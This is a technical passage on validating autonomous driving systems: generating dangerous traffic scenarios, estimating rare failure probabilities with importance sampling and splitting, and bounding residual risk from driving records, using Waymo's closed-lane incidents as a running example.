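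*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents a traffic model called STRIVE. It represents each vehicle's possible future by a short list of numbers, which a decoder turns into a path. Small changes to the numbers give different but still realistic driving. An optimiser changes them to bring some vehicle closer to the tested car, with penalties for unlikely behaviour and for collisions between the other vehicles. The optimiser doesn't need to choose the colliding vehicle in advance.

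STRIVE modified recorded scenes and made a simple rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of them, compared with 1.2% of the unmodified scenes. In a separate comparison on recorded drives, a simpler method used no traffic model and pushed one vehicle towards the tested car. Its attacking vehicles accelerated about twice as hard as STRIVE's and left the drivable area more often. To examine the variety of collisions, Rempe and colleagues sorted them into ten clusters by the other vehicle's direction and heading. Head-on crashes were the most common, partly because the planner could not change lanes, so the clusters reflected the planner's weaknesses as well as the range of crashes the generator could produce.

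Diffusion models learn by adding noise to recorded examples and training a network to remove it. To generate a scene, they start with pure noise and remove it a little at a time. At each step, testers can shift the unfinished scene towards a goal, such as a smaller distance between the truck and the car. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several variations, including DiffScene, which first learns to generate safe traffic from natural driving and then applies objectives that make it dangerous. Taking many small steps is slow, and errors can accumulate. *RiskFlow* (2026) generates the scene in one step to avoid both problems.

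*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) uses a diffusion model, AdvScene, to choose vehicles' starting positions. Vehicles that overlap at the start are one basic sign of an unrealistic scene. The overlap rate was 8.88% for the basic model and 8.69% after further training to favour dangerous scenes, compared with 15.99% for an earlier method. Even at the lower rates, testers have to filter out many impossible scenes.

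Measures of success need similar care. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to guide a diffusion model. It measures how often the intended vehicle hits the tested car first, in one attempt or in any of three. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the three-attempt score would be 66%. The paper also measures whether the collision has the requested geometry. This matters to a tester studying what happens when a truck blocks the merge, since a rear-end crash would not show that.

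For ordinary traffic, the most common measure of realism is the score used in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the score estimates how probable the recorded future is, given many simulated futures from the same start. It ranges from 0 to 1 and combines speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO, a conventional rule-based simulator, a score of 0.653, or 86.9% of the best learned model's score. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the organisers change the formula each year, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

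A high realism score is weak evidence that a generator's crashes are realistic, because recorded drives contain hardly any crashes to compare them with. Even in ordinary traffic, a model can score well despite important faults. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a comparison in which the model with the best realism score (0.755) had a higher collision rate than the paper's own models.

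### Language models

A language model can turn a description such as "right lane closed, one cone missing, worker beyond the gap" into a file that places each object and sets its movement, so testers can change a phrase instead of rewriting the file. They can also start from real crashes. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) cites a US government database of more than 2,500 crash reports with written accounts and diagrams. Its method converts a report and its diagram into Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios, and generates thousands of variations in weather, behaviour and timing. Earlier methods often ignored the diagrams or produced files with syntax errors and contradictions.

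Thousands of variations on one crash may represent a single failure mode. A scenario library built only from crash reports would also leave out Waymo's closed-lane events, which involved no reported collisions, so testers should add near misses, passenger complaints and police reports.

*FaultGene* (2026) offers some evidence that tests written with a language model resemble those written by people. It compares the two on a driving system with deliberately injected faults, such as dropped camera frames. In both sets of tests, dropped frames affected overtaking most, wide turns moderately and following another vehicle least, although the success rates differed. The shared order can help decide which weakness to investigate first but, as with hazard lists, it doesn't show that the language model can find anything new.

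### World models that generate sensor data

Traffic models usually produce only positions on a map. To test perception as well, developers use *world models*, which generate the sensor data. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that creates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce laser scans as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulation by describing a change in words, moving road users, altering the road layout, or giving the car different driving commands. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

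For the closed lane, a tester could take a recorded freeway drive, change it to night, add a work zone and let the car steer towards the gap. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. They show a wide range of scenes, but not that the generated laser scan of an elephant is accurate or that the car responds to it as it would to a real one. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

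*GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the British self-driving company Wayve that generates video for several camera views at once. Users can set the car's speed and path, the country, the weather, the type of lanes and the positions of other road users. Autonomous Vehicle International repeats Wayve's claims that simulated tests with the model's successor, GAIA-3, closely match real driving and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold. Rejecting fewer tests saves work, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how many failures the accepted tests uncover. NVIDIA has released the code and weights of its own world model, OmniDreams, so outsiders can check it.

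### Dangerous, plausible and avoidable

Making a generator favour dangerous scenarios more strongly usually makes its scenarios less plausible. When Warner and colleagues raised AST's penalty for a run without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of collisions rose from 72% to 96%, while the average log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360. The pattern was uneven at other settings, but smaller penalties generally produced more probable errors and fewer crashes. AdvScene shows a similar trade-off. When its developers specified a starting arrangement, the mismatch with real starting speeds rose from 0.18 to 1.18, although most other measures of realism changed little. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) notes that most of the leading models in Waymo's realism challenge cannot be steered in this way.

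Testers should therefore rank scenarios by the likelihood of each failure as well as its severity. They also need milder versions of each dangerous scenario. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that passing the hardest test generally does not mean a driving system will pass easier ones, although it normally does for a brake. A car might stop for a completely collapsed row of cones but drive through a row with one missing.

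Some generated collisions are useless because no driver could have avoided them. Evaluators can identify these by calculating the braking needed. Warner and colleagues called a collision unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which applied to four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling. On average, the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The truck might have avoided some of these crashes by acting sooner, so this test may misclassify avoidable collisions as unavoidable.

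The check for whether a collision is avoidable should begin when the first warning becomes visible. In the closed-lane scenario, if the worker steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 65 mph, the car would have to brake at more than 10 metres per second squared to stop in time, even with no reaction time, so the collision looks unavoidable. If the car had slowed to 45 mph when it first detected the cones, it would have needed to brake at only about 5 metres per second squared.

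STRIVE checks more completely by keeping the other vehicles' paths fixed and searching for a path on which the tested car avoids them all. It found such a path for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions and discarded the rest. A failed search doesn't prove that a collision was unavoidable, especially since the search is weighted toward paths that resemble ordinary driving.

Other methods filter out unavoidable collisions during generation. *FREA* (2024) and *SaFeR* (2026) estimate the *largest feasible region*, the set of situations from which the car could still avoid a collision. *SaFeR* assigns each moment a value of −1 if the vehicles are far enough apart and a penalty *M* if they are too close. Each way of driving is scored by its worst moment, and the situation takes the score of the best way of driving, so a score of −1 means the car can still avoid a collision. The generator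 then keeps the other vehicle's actions inside this region. *FREA* reports many more near misses and far fewer unavoidable collisions with this approach. Because *SaFeR* learns the region's boundary from recorded data, it could be wrong in the unusual situations that testers want to explore.

Even unavoidable collisions are worth keeping in a separate file. They can show whether a car braked enough to reduce the harm, though they can't show that it should have prevented the crash.

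### Whether the generator shares the car's gaps

If a generator learns from the same kind of recordings as the car, both may lack the same situations. Testers could then generate a million scenarios without producing one unlike anything in the car's training data. STRIVE's training data, for example, contained no collisions, which made them hard to generate, so Rempe and colleagues had to relax the penalty for unlikely behaviour on the vehicles closest to crashing. A generator can also miss situations because of how it represents a scene. STRIVE covers only cars and trucks moving on a stored map, so it cannot produce a missing cone.

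But STRIVE produced collisions even though its training data contained none. It recombined ordinary movements into dangerous ones, which may be enough to expose many failures. Recombination works well for situations like the closed lane, whose elements are mostly familiar, but poorly for a police traffic break if the training data contained nothing like it.

STRIVE passes every path through a simple model of how vehicles steer and accelerate, so unusual movements remain physically possible. AST needs no driving recordings if engineers can specify the range of disturbances. It can test a sensor error or a swerve that nobody has recorded, but it won't add a jet fighter or a cone unless someone has included it as an option.

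Waymo argues that its model can simulate situations its fleet never observed because Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of video. This is plausible for things people often film, such as elephants, but less convincing for the worn tape and displaced cones of a badly managed work zone, which few people film. Waymo made this argument in February 2026, and its cars still entered closed freeway lanes in May and again that autumn, so the ability to generate rare scenes was not enough to prevent these errors.

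People can describe scenarios that are missing from the data. A highway patrol officer could describe a traffic break in two sentences, and a language model could turn the description into a test. This is probably the most reliable way to generate such scenarios, because the knowledge comes from outside the recordings. It still requires evaluators to ask the right person and the generator to produce what that person meant.

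Better evidence would come from generated failures that later happened, or that people had found independently. In ACAS X, for example, the search found a coordination problem that the developers had learned of in another way. But *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that failures found in simulators and other substitutes often do not transfer to the real system. Its method uses a few tests on the target system to correct the substitute's predictions, then chooses further tests that are likely to fail in different ways. Across driving and two kinds of robot task, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

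Developers could test for shared gaps by saving a copy of the generator on a fixed date, letting it produce scenarios for several months, and comparing the failures with incidents that happened after that date. For the May closures, a copy saved in March would have to produce a car driving between cones into an occupied work zone, without anyone adding that description afterwards. If it produced hundreds of cut-ins but no closed lanes, the developer would have found a gap in the generator.

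## Estimating how often rare failures would occur

Search methods and generative models can find failures, but testers still need to estimate the probability of failure under the nominal distribution, in which scenarios occur at their natural frequencies. Sampling scenarios directly from this distribution is simple but takes an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling and splitting need far fewer runs, but both can produce an estimate that looks precise and is badly wrong.

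### The cost of plain random testing

Suppose the car enters the closed lane on one approach in a million, so its failure probability *P* is 10⁻⁶. A tester draws *N* approaches from the nominal distribution, simulates them and divides the number of failures by *N*. Each run scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of *P*(1 − *P*). Averaging *N* independent runs divides the variance by *N*. The standard error is the square root of that, and dividing it by *P* gives the relative standard error:

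√((1 − *P*) / (*PN*)) ≈ 1/√(*PN*)

*PN* is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At one failure per million runs, that takes 100 million runs, or about 190 years of simulated driving if each run lasts a minute. Halving the error would take four times as many runs. A company with thousands of processors could do this once, but it would have to do it again after every software update.

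### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw scenarios from a proposal distribution that makes dangerous approaches more common, then count each failure for less. If *p*(*x*) is the nominal probability of scenario *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the proposal, the scenario's weight is

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

and the estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failures divided by *N*. A scenario that is a hundred times as common in the tests as on the road therefore counts for a hundredth. The correction works because each scenario turns up with probability *q*(*x*) and counts for *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so on average it contributes *p*(*x*), exactly as in plain testing. This holds only if *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever the car can fail.

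Suppose a proposal makes the one-in-a-million failures occur in 10% of tests, and each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The relative standard error is then √(0.9/(0.1*N*)) = √(9/*N*), which falls to 10% at 900 runs. Those runs contain about 90 failures, nearly as many as the 100 million plain runs would.

In importance sampling, giving failures equal weights matters as much as drawing more of them. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives the ideal proposal distribution, which for a failure probability *P* would draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal *P*, so a single run would give *P* exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing *P*, but practical proposals can aim to approximate it.

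Weights become very unequal in long sequences, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. In the invented search for closed-lane failures, each second brought glare with probability 0.03, a truck alongside with probability 0.07, or nothing with probability 0.90. Suppose the proposal raises the probability of glare to 0.3 and of a truck to 0.2, leaving 0.5 for nothing. A four-second run with two seconds of glare, one with a truck and one with nothing has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 1.8 = 0.0063. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of about 1.65 with each step. It is about 7 after four steps and about 470 million after 40, so a handful of runs would dominate most estimates.

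*Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce estimates with infinite variance. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) finds that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions with many possible states.

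Hesterberg suggests three checks: the average weight should be close to 1, a few runs should not dominate the error calculation, and the effective sample size should be reasonably large. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 90 failures each have a weight of 10⁻⁵ and one more has a weight of 10⁻³, that one run accounts for over half of the estimate. Applied to the 91 failures alone, the formula gives an effective sample size of fewer than four equally weighted failures.

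### A failure region that the proposal leaves out

The checks work only on failures that appear in the tests. Suppose a search finds that the car enters the closed lane when glare hides the gap and a truck blocks the merge, so the testers build a proposal full of glare and trucks on dry nights. The car also enters closed lanes on wet nights, when the old paint shines brighter than the tape. Each kind of failure has a probability of one in a million, so the true total is two in a million.

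The 900 tests include no wet nights, so the testers will report a failure rate of about one in a million, with a relative error of about 10%, when the true rate is about two in a million. Even if the proposal included wet nights at their natural frequency, the chance of seeing a wet-night failure in 900 tests would be about 0.1%.

Hesterberg notes that such a gap may be impossible to detect from the observed weights, because the tests may contain no runs from the neglected part. The average weight provides only weak evidence of the gap. If 5% of real approaches happen on wet nights and the tests include none of them, the average will settle near 0.95 instead of 1, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

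Testers commonly build a proposal by "tilting" the nominal distribution towards one kind of danger, which makes this mistake likely. Hansen, Wrage and colleagues point out in *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* that tilting is ineffective when the failures lie in separate regions. For example, if a system fails both in glare and on wet nights, making glare more frequent doesn't help testers find the wet-night failures.

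### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg's remedy for a poor proposal is to draw some of the tests from the nominal distribution. If *s*(*x*) is the targeted distribution and α is its share of the tests, the *defensive mixture* is

*q*(*x*) = α*s*(*x*) + (1 − α)*p*(*x*)

Since *q*(*x*) is never less than (1 − α)*p*(*x*), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If 10% of the draws come from the nominal distribution, the largest possible weight is 10, and for rare failures the variance is at most about ten times that of plain testing. Hesterberg generally takes between 10% and 50% of the draws from the nominal distribution.

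This protection requires few extra runs. In the example, drawing 10% of the tests from the nominal distribution reduces the share of failing tests from 10% to 9%, so the testers need about 1,010 runs instead of 900. However, the nominal draws are unlikely to include a wet-night failure. There are only about 100 of them, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being such a failure, so the chance of seeing one is about 10⁻⁴.

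If a wet-night failure did appear, it would have a weight of 10 and add about one percentage point to the estimated failure probability, which is 5,000 times the true value. In 9,999 out of 10,000 such test campaigns, the testers would report about half the true probability, and in the remaining one they would report far too high a figure. The average over all the campaigns is correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a developer runs only one campaign. To have a 95% chance of seeing a wet-night failure, the testers would need about 3 million nominal draws, or 30 million runs in total.

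Testers therefore have to find the failure regions first and give each one its own part of the proposal. Hesterberg did this for an electricity company that could run out of oil in any of three winter months, or through a combination of them. The probability of a shortage was about 0.3%. For estimating that probability, a proposal with one targeted part was about 12 times as efficient as plain sampling, and one with a part for each of the seven combinations of months was about 55 times as efficient.

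For the closed lane, the testers can base the parts on the rows of the hazard table. If they split the targeted draws between glare with trucks and wet nights, and each part makes its own failures occur 10% of the time, 900 runs will again give a 10% error, this time around the correct total. The estimate will still omit any failure region missing from both the table and the search results.

### Splitting

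Splitting does not need a proposal. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, introduced a version for engineering structures and other systems. It treats a rare failure as the last in a chain of events, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. For the closed lane, these events can be smaller and smaller margins before the first cone:

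| Stage | Margin below | Share of runs from the previous stage | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 m | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 23 m | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 16 m | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 m | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4 m | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 m (enters the lane) | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The testers start with 1,000 runs from the nominal distribution and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among those 100 becomes the first threshold. They then make 900 varied copies of these runs, all still below the threshold, and repeat the process until the threshold reaches zero. They estimate the failure probability by multiplying the shares of runs that fell below each threshold.

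*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies this method to driverless cars, and keeps a fixed share of the runs at each stage so that nobody has to choose the thresholds in advance. *Simulation based reliability method*, from the software library FFPACK, gives 10% to 30% as the usual share to keep. There are several ways to vary the copies. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), for example, a copy repeats the original drive up to a branching point, and the simulator then generates a new continuation.

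The six stages take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the runs were independent, each stage would have a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5%, and the six together would have an error of about 23%. Reducing the combined error to 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or about 30,000 in total. The actual number is higher because the copies resemble their originals, so the runs are not independent. This method needs many more runs than the 900 that importance sampling takes with a good proposal, but still thousands of times fewer than plain testing.

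Splitting can also miss a failure region, because it reaches failures through near misses, and a system with learned perception may fail without any. On a wet night, the network might follow the old paint straight into the closed lane, while on a slightly drier night it merges with a comfortable 42 metres to spare. The first stage would discard the drier run, so no copy of it could become the failure. *Asymptotic subset simulation* (2025) warns that splitting may fail to move its samples towards the important failure regions. Adaptive splitting converges on the right answer as the number of runs per stage grows without limit, but this does not guarantee an accurate estimate with only 1,000.

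### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated traffic to endanger the car under test and recorded how much less likely each manoeuvre would be on a real road.

All the vehicles normally follow a model of natural driving built from large recordings of drivers in Michigan. At each moment, a separate calculation identifies the most dangerous vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. Because the traffic behaves naturally the rest of the time, most steps contribute a ratio of 1 to the run's weight, which keeps the weights from exploding in long sequences.

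The network trains only on safety-critical moments, so in the simplest setting it skipped 99.8% of the time steps. The training penalises each crash according to its weight, so lowering the average penalty lowers the variance of the estimate. But a network that generates its own training data could also lower the penalty by avoiding certain crashes. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the tests underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by generating the training data with a fixed rule, under which the chosen vehicle made its dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

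They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
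| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The first row matches the formula for plain testing. An error of 30% at 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes, which take 190 million tests at the natural rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. The trained traffic raised the crash rate to 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times the natural rate, but reduced the number of tests by a factor of only 2,100. Most of the difference is due to unequal weights, since the 91,000 tests contained nearly 300 crashes, when 30 equally weighted ones would have been enough.

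Feng and colleagues also compared the weighted results with 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic, and the crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. This is a much stronger check than most such methods receive. But at the natural rate those tests would contain only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate estimated from them has a relative standard error of about 16%, and the comparison could easily miss a rare type of crash.

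The track results deserve more caution than the simulated ones. The team used simplified traffic models to keep the number of track tests manageable, so the 160,000-fold ratio is not an improvement on the 2,100-fold one. The real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover its perception. The scenarios varied only other vehicles and the shape of the road, which are two of the six layers for describing a scene. These crash rates therefore cannot include crashes caused by the car misreading a row of cones.

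### Certifying an upper limit

An estimate with a standard error still leaves open how high the true rate might be. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine a defensive mixture with a formula for an upper limit. They start with a set of conditions that a simplified model rates as safe, such as the speeds and distances from which a car should be able to stop. A statistical model learns roughly where the failures lie by choosing informative tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The mixture then draws extra tests from that region, and with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

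*M* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1))

Here *M* is the weighted estimate, *V* is the variance of the weighted results in the sample, and *W* is the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α). The formula works only with the defensive mixture, because without it *W* could be infinite.

In the first experiment, a car with adaptive cruise control had to avoid hitting the car ahead. The set of supposedly safe conditions assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3. The true failure probability, from 100 million plain runs, was 0.845%. Running ten times as many tests shrank the gap between the upper limit and this figure about tenfold, compared with about threefold for plain testing. This advantage cannot last indefinitely, because some tests in a mixture always pass, so *V* never reaches zero and the square-root term dominates once there are enough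 tests.

The second experiment used a simulated four-rotor drone, which had to stay between 0.92 and 1.5 metres above the ground after the first second of a five-second flight. The learned failure region missed some failures, and the team drew 85% of the tests from the nominal distribution. After a million runs, with β set to one in a million, the upper limit on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain testing. The true rate was about 1.37%.

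The improvement is modest, and neither kind of failure was very rare. With a failure rate of 1.37%, the roughly 850,000 nominal draws would contain over 11,000 failures, so the mixture could easily make up for an incomplete failure region. If the failure rate were one in a million, the same draws would contain about one failure, and the last term of the formula alone would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or 40 times the failure probability. The study shows that the formula can work for failure rates of around one in a hundred, but evaluating driverless cars requires it to work for failures thousands of times rarer.

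### When the nominal distribution is wrong

Plain testing, importance sampling and splitting all need the nominal distribution, which testers build from expert knowledge or recorded data. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, the assurance company that employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, lists the choice of this distribution among the assumptions that the certified limit depends on.

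Suppose the testers assume that one lane closure in 10,000 has a damaged row of cones, and that the car drives through one damaged row in 100. If it never fails otherwise, its estimated failure probability is one in a million per closure. In a city where damaged rows are five times as common, the true probability is five in a million. The standard error doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only random variation from sampling. Running ten times as many tests would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

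Errors compound when a failure takes several steps. If a failure requires ten disturbances in a row, and the nominal distribution understates the probability of each by a fifth, the estimated probability of failure will be about a ninth of the true one.

Situations absent from the recordings are an even bigger problem. If the testers fit the nominal distribution to data without a police traffic break, they may give such breaks a probability of zero. Any failure during a break then has zero weight and adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, even if a test has exposed it. The testers have to get the frequency of breaks from another source, such as highway patrol logs.

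Like plain testing, measuring these frequencies takes many observations when the events are rare. To know within 10% how often rows of cones are damaged, someone has to observe about 100 damaged rows. If one row in 10,000 is damaged, that means inspecting about a million closures. This is a hundredth of the 100 million closures needed to measure the failures directly, and people can inspect cones without a driverless car.

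Testers can at least find out how much an error in the nominal distribution would matter. Hesterberg points out that one set of runs can serve many nominal distributions, because only the weights change. To see what happens if damaged rows are five times as common, testers multiply the weights of failures involving those rows by five, without new simulations. This works as long as the original tests covered those conditions well. For methods without weights, testers may have to repeat the estimate for each distribution. *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) uses splitting to reduce the computation needed for this kind of analysis.

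The estimate combines the car's rate of driving through damaged rows, one in 100, with the testers' assumption that one row in 10,000 is damaged. Reporting the two figures separately also helps, because an operator in another city can replace the second with a local one. The first may need adjusting too, since it is an average over gap widths, lighting and traffic, which also vary between cities.

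## Stating how much confidence there is in the remaining risk

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the rates of failures that testers know how to trigger. Residual risk also includes failures that no test has triggered, and the main evidence about those is a record of the car driving without failure. An evaluator can use this record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. For the worst outcomes, though, bringing that limit down to the rate for human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles, and a software change can invalidate much of the evidence.

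### The rule of three

Suppose the car wrongly enters each closed lane with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of passing *n* closures without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% upper limit, the evaluator finds the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

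*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate after 3,000 closures without a failure. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take 3 million closures without a failure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95% limit on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. This is weaker than a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, which is how people often read it. That chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

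The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 closures came from 30 work zones that the fleet passed 100 times each, and the car always behaves the same way at a given work zone, the record contains only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. Oddly, confidence in a low failure rate can eventually approach 100% in this model when the record includes some failures. A plausible explanation is that a mixed record shows that the trials differ, whereas an unbroken run of successes could be one success repeated.

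### How many miles it takes

The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on US roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths). Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

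If deaths occur, the test has to be longer. A test that allows *k* deaths must be long enough that a fleet at the human rate would have *k* or fewer only 5% of the time. If λ is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, allowing one death requires exp(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 4.74.

| Deaths during the test | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
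| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that extending a test after a disappointing result raises the chance of passing a bad system. If a team plans for 275 million miles but would extend the test to 435 million after one death, a fleet with exactly the human death rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

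A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. By RAND's method, a fleet that is 20% safer than people would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it is safer. Over that distance, one would expect about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the fleet's rate, a difference just large enough to distinguish from random variation.

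### What driverless fleets have shown so far

In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Slotkin's 2025 analysis of Waymo's record covered roughly 100 million miles with no human driver. Waymo recalled almost 3,900 cars in June 2026. If each averaged 100 to 200 miles a day, they would add between 140 and 280 million miles a year, so a rough estimate of the total by late 2026 is a few hundred million miles.

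At about that distance, a record without deaths would show that the fleet is at least as safe as the average US driver of 2013. One or two deaths would make the record inconclusive, so the result could depend on whether the evaluator counts a death in a crash that another driver caused.

The mileage is ample for injuries, which are far more common than deaths. RAND reports 77 injuries per 100 million miles for 2013, about 70 times the death rate. A fleet with half that injury rate would have about 39 injuries in 100 million miles. If its true rate were the same as that of human drivers, the chance of a count that low would be about one in a million. Much less driving has already been informative. In 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023, Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80.

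The comparison still depends on a fair benchmark. Koopman objects to baselines that count only crashes that were mostly the car's fault, or that compare driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones. He also argues that a net failure rate leaves out much of what matters, such as negligent driving and risk shifted from one group of people to another. Waymo's closed-lane events, for example, don't change its injury rate.

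### Why testing alone cannot reach the lowest rates

Some industries need far lower failure rates than any test can demonstrate. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures as one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous operation for 1,000 aircraft. Two papers from 1993, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, pointed out that no feasible amount of testing can justify confidence that software meets a low enough target. A reply to Koopman on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025 compares RAND's conclusion with theirs.

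A clean record is also weaker evidence of future safety than people tend to expect. If an evaluator starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then observes *n* failure-free miles, the probability that the next *m* miles will also be failure-free is *n*/(*n* + *m*). After a hundred million clean miles, there is only an even chance that the next hundred million will be clean, and a large fleet could drive that far within a year.

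Driving is a less extreme case than aviation. At an average of 30 mph, human driving results in about one death per 3 million hours, a rate some 300 times aviation's limit, so a large fleet can eventually drive enough miles to demonstrate its safety. But most of those miles come after release, and showing that a car is safe before it carries passengers also requires other evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

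Evaluators usually know something about a system before road testing begins, from inspecting its design and seeing simulator and track results. *Bayesian* statistics combines this knowledge with road-test results. The evaluator chooses a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. When tests produce no failures, the choice of prior matters a great deal. A flat prior, which treats all rates alike, reproduces RAND's 275 million miles. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for evaluators who want to assume little, puts more weight on rates near zero and reduces the required distance to about 176 million miles.

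Strigini, Zhao and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference* so that evaluators can avoid assumptions they can't defend. The evaluator states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after testing.

For the closed lane, suppose the developer wants to claim that the car enters at most one closed lane in 10,000. From earlier tests, the evaluator is 80% confident that it meets a stricter engineering goal of one in 100,000. The worst prior consistent with this belief has just two values:

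- It puts 80% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate that still meets the goal.
- It puts the other 20% just above one in 10,000. A car with this rate misses the claim by the smallest possible amount, so testing is least likely to expose it.

Now the car passes 17,300 closures without a failure. A car at the goal would manage this with a probability of 84%, and one just above the claimed limit with a probability of 18%. The updated confidence in the claim is

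0.8 × 0.84 / (0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.18) ≈ 0.95

In general, if *c* is the required confidence, θ the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and *p* the claimed limit, the number of clean trials is approximately

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*p* − ε)

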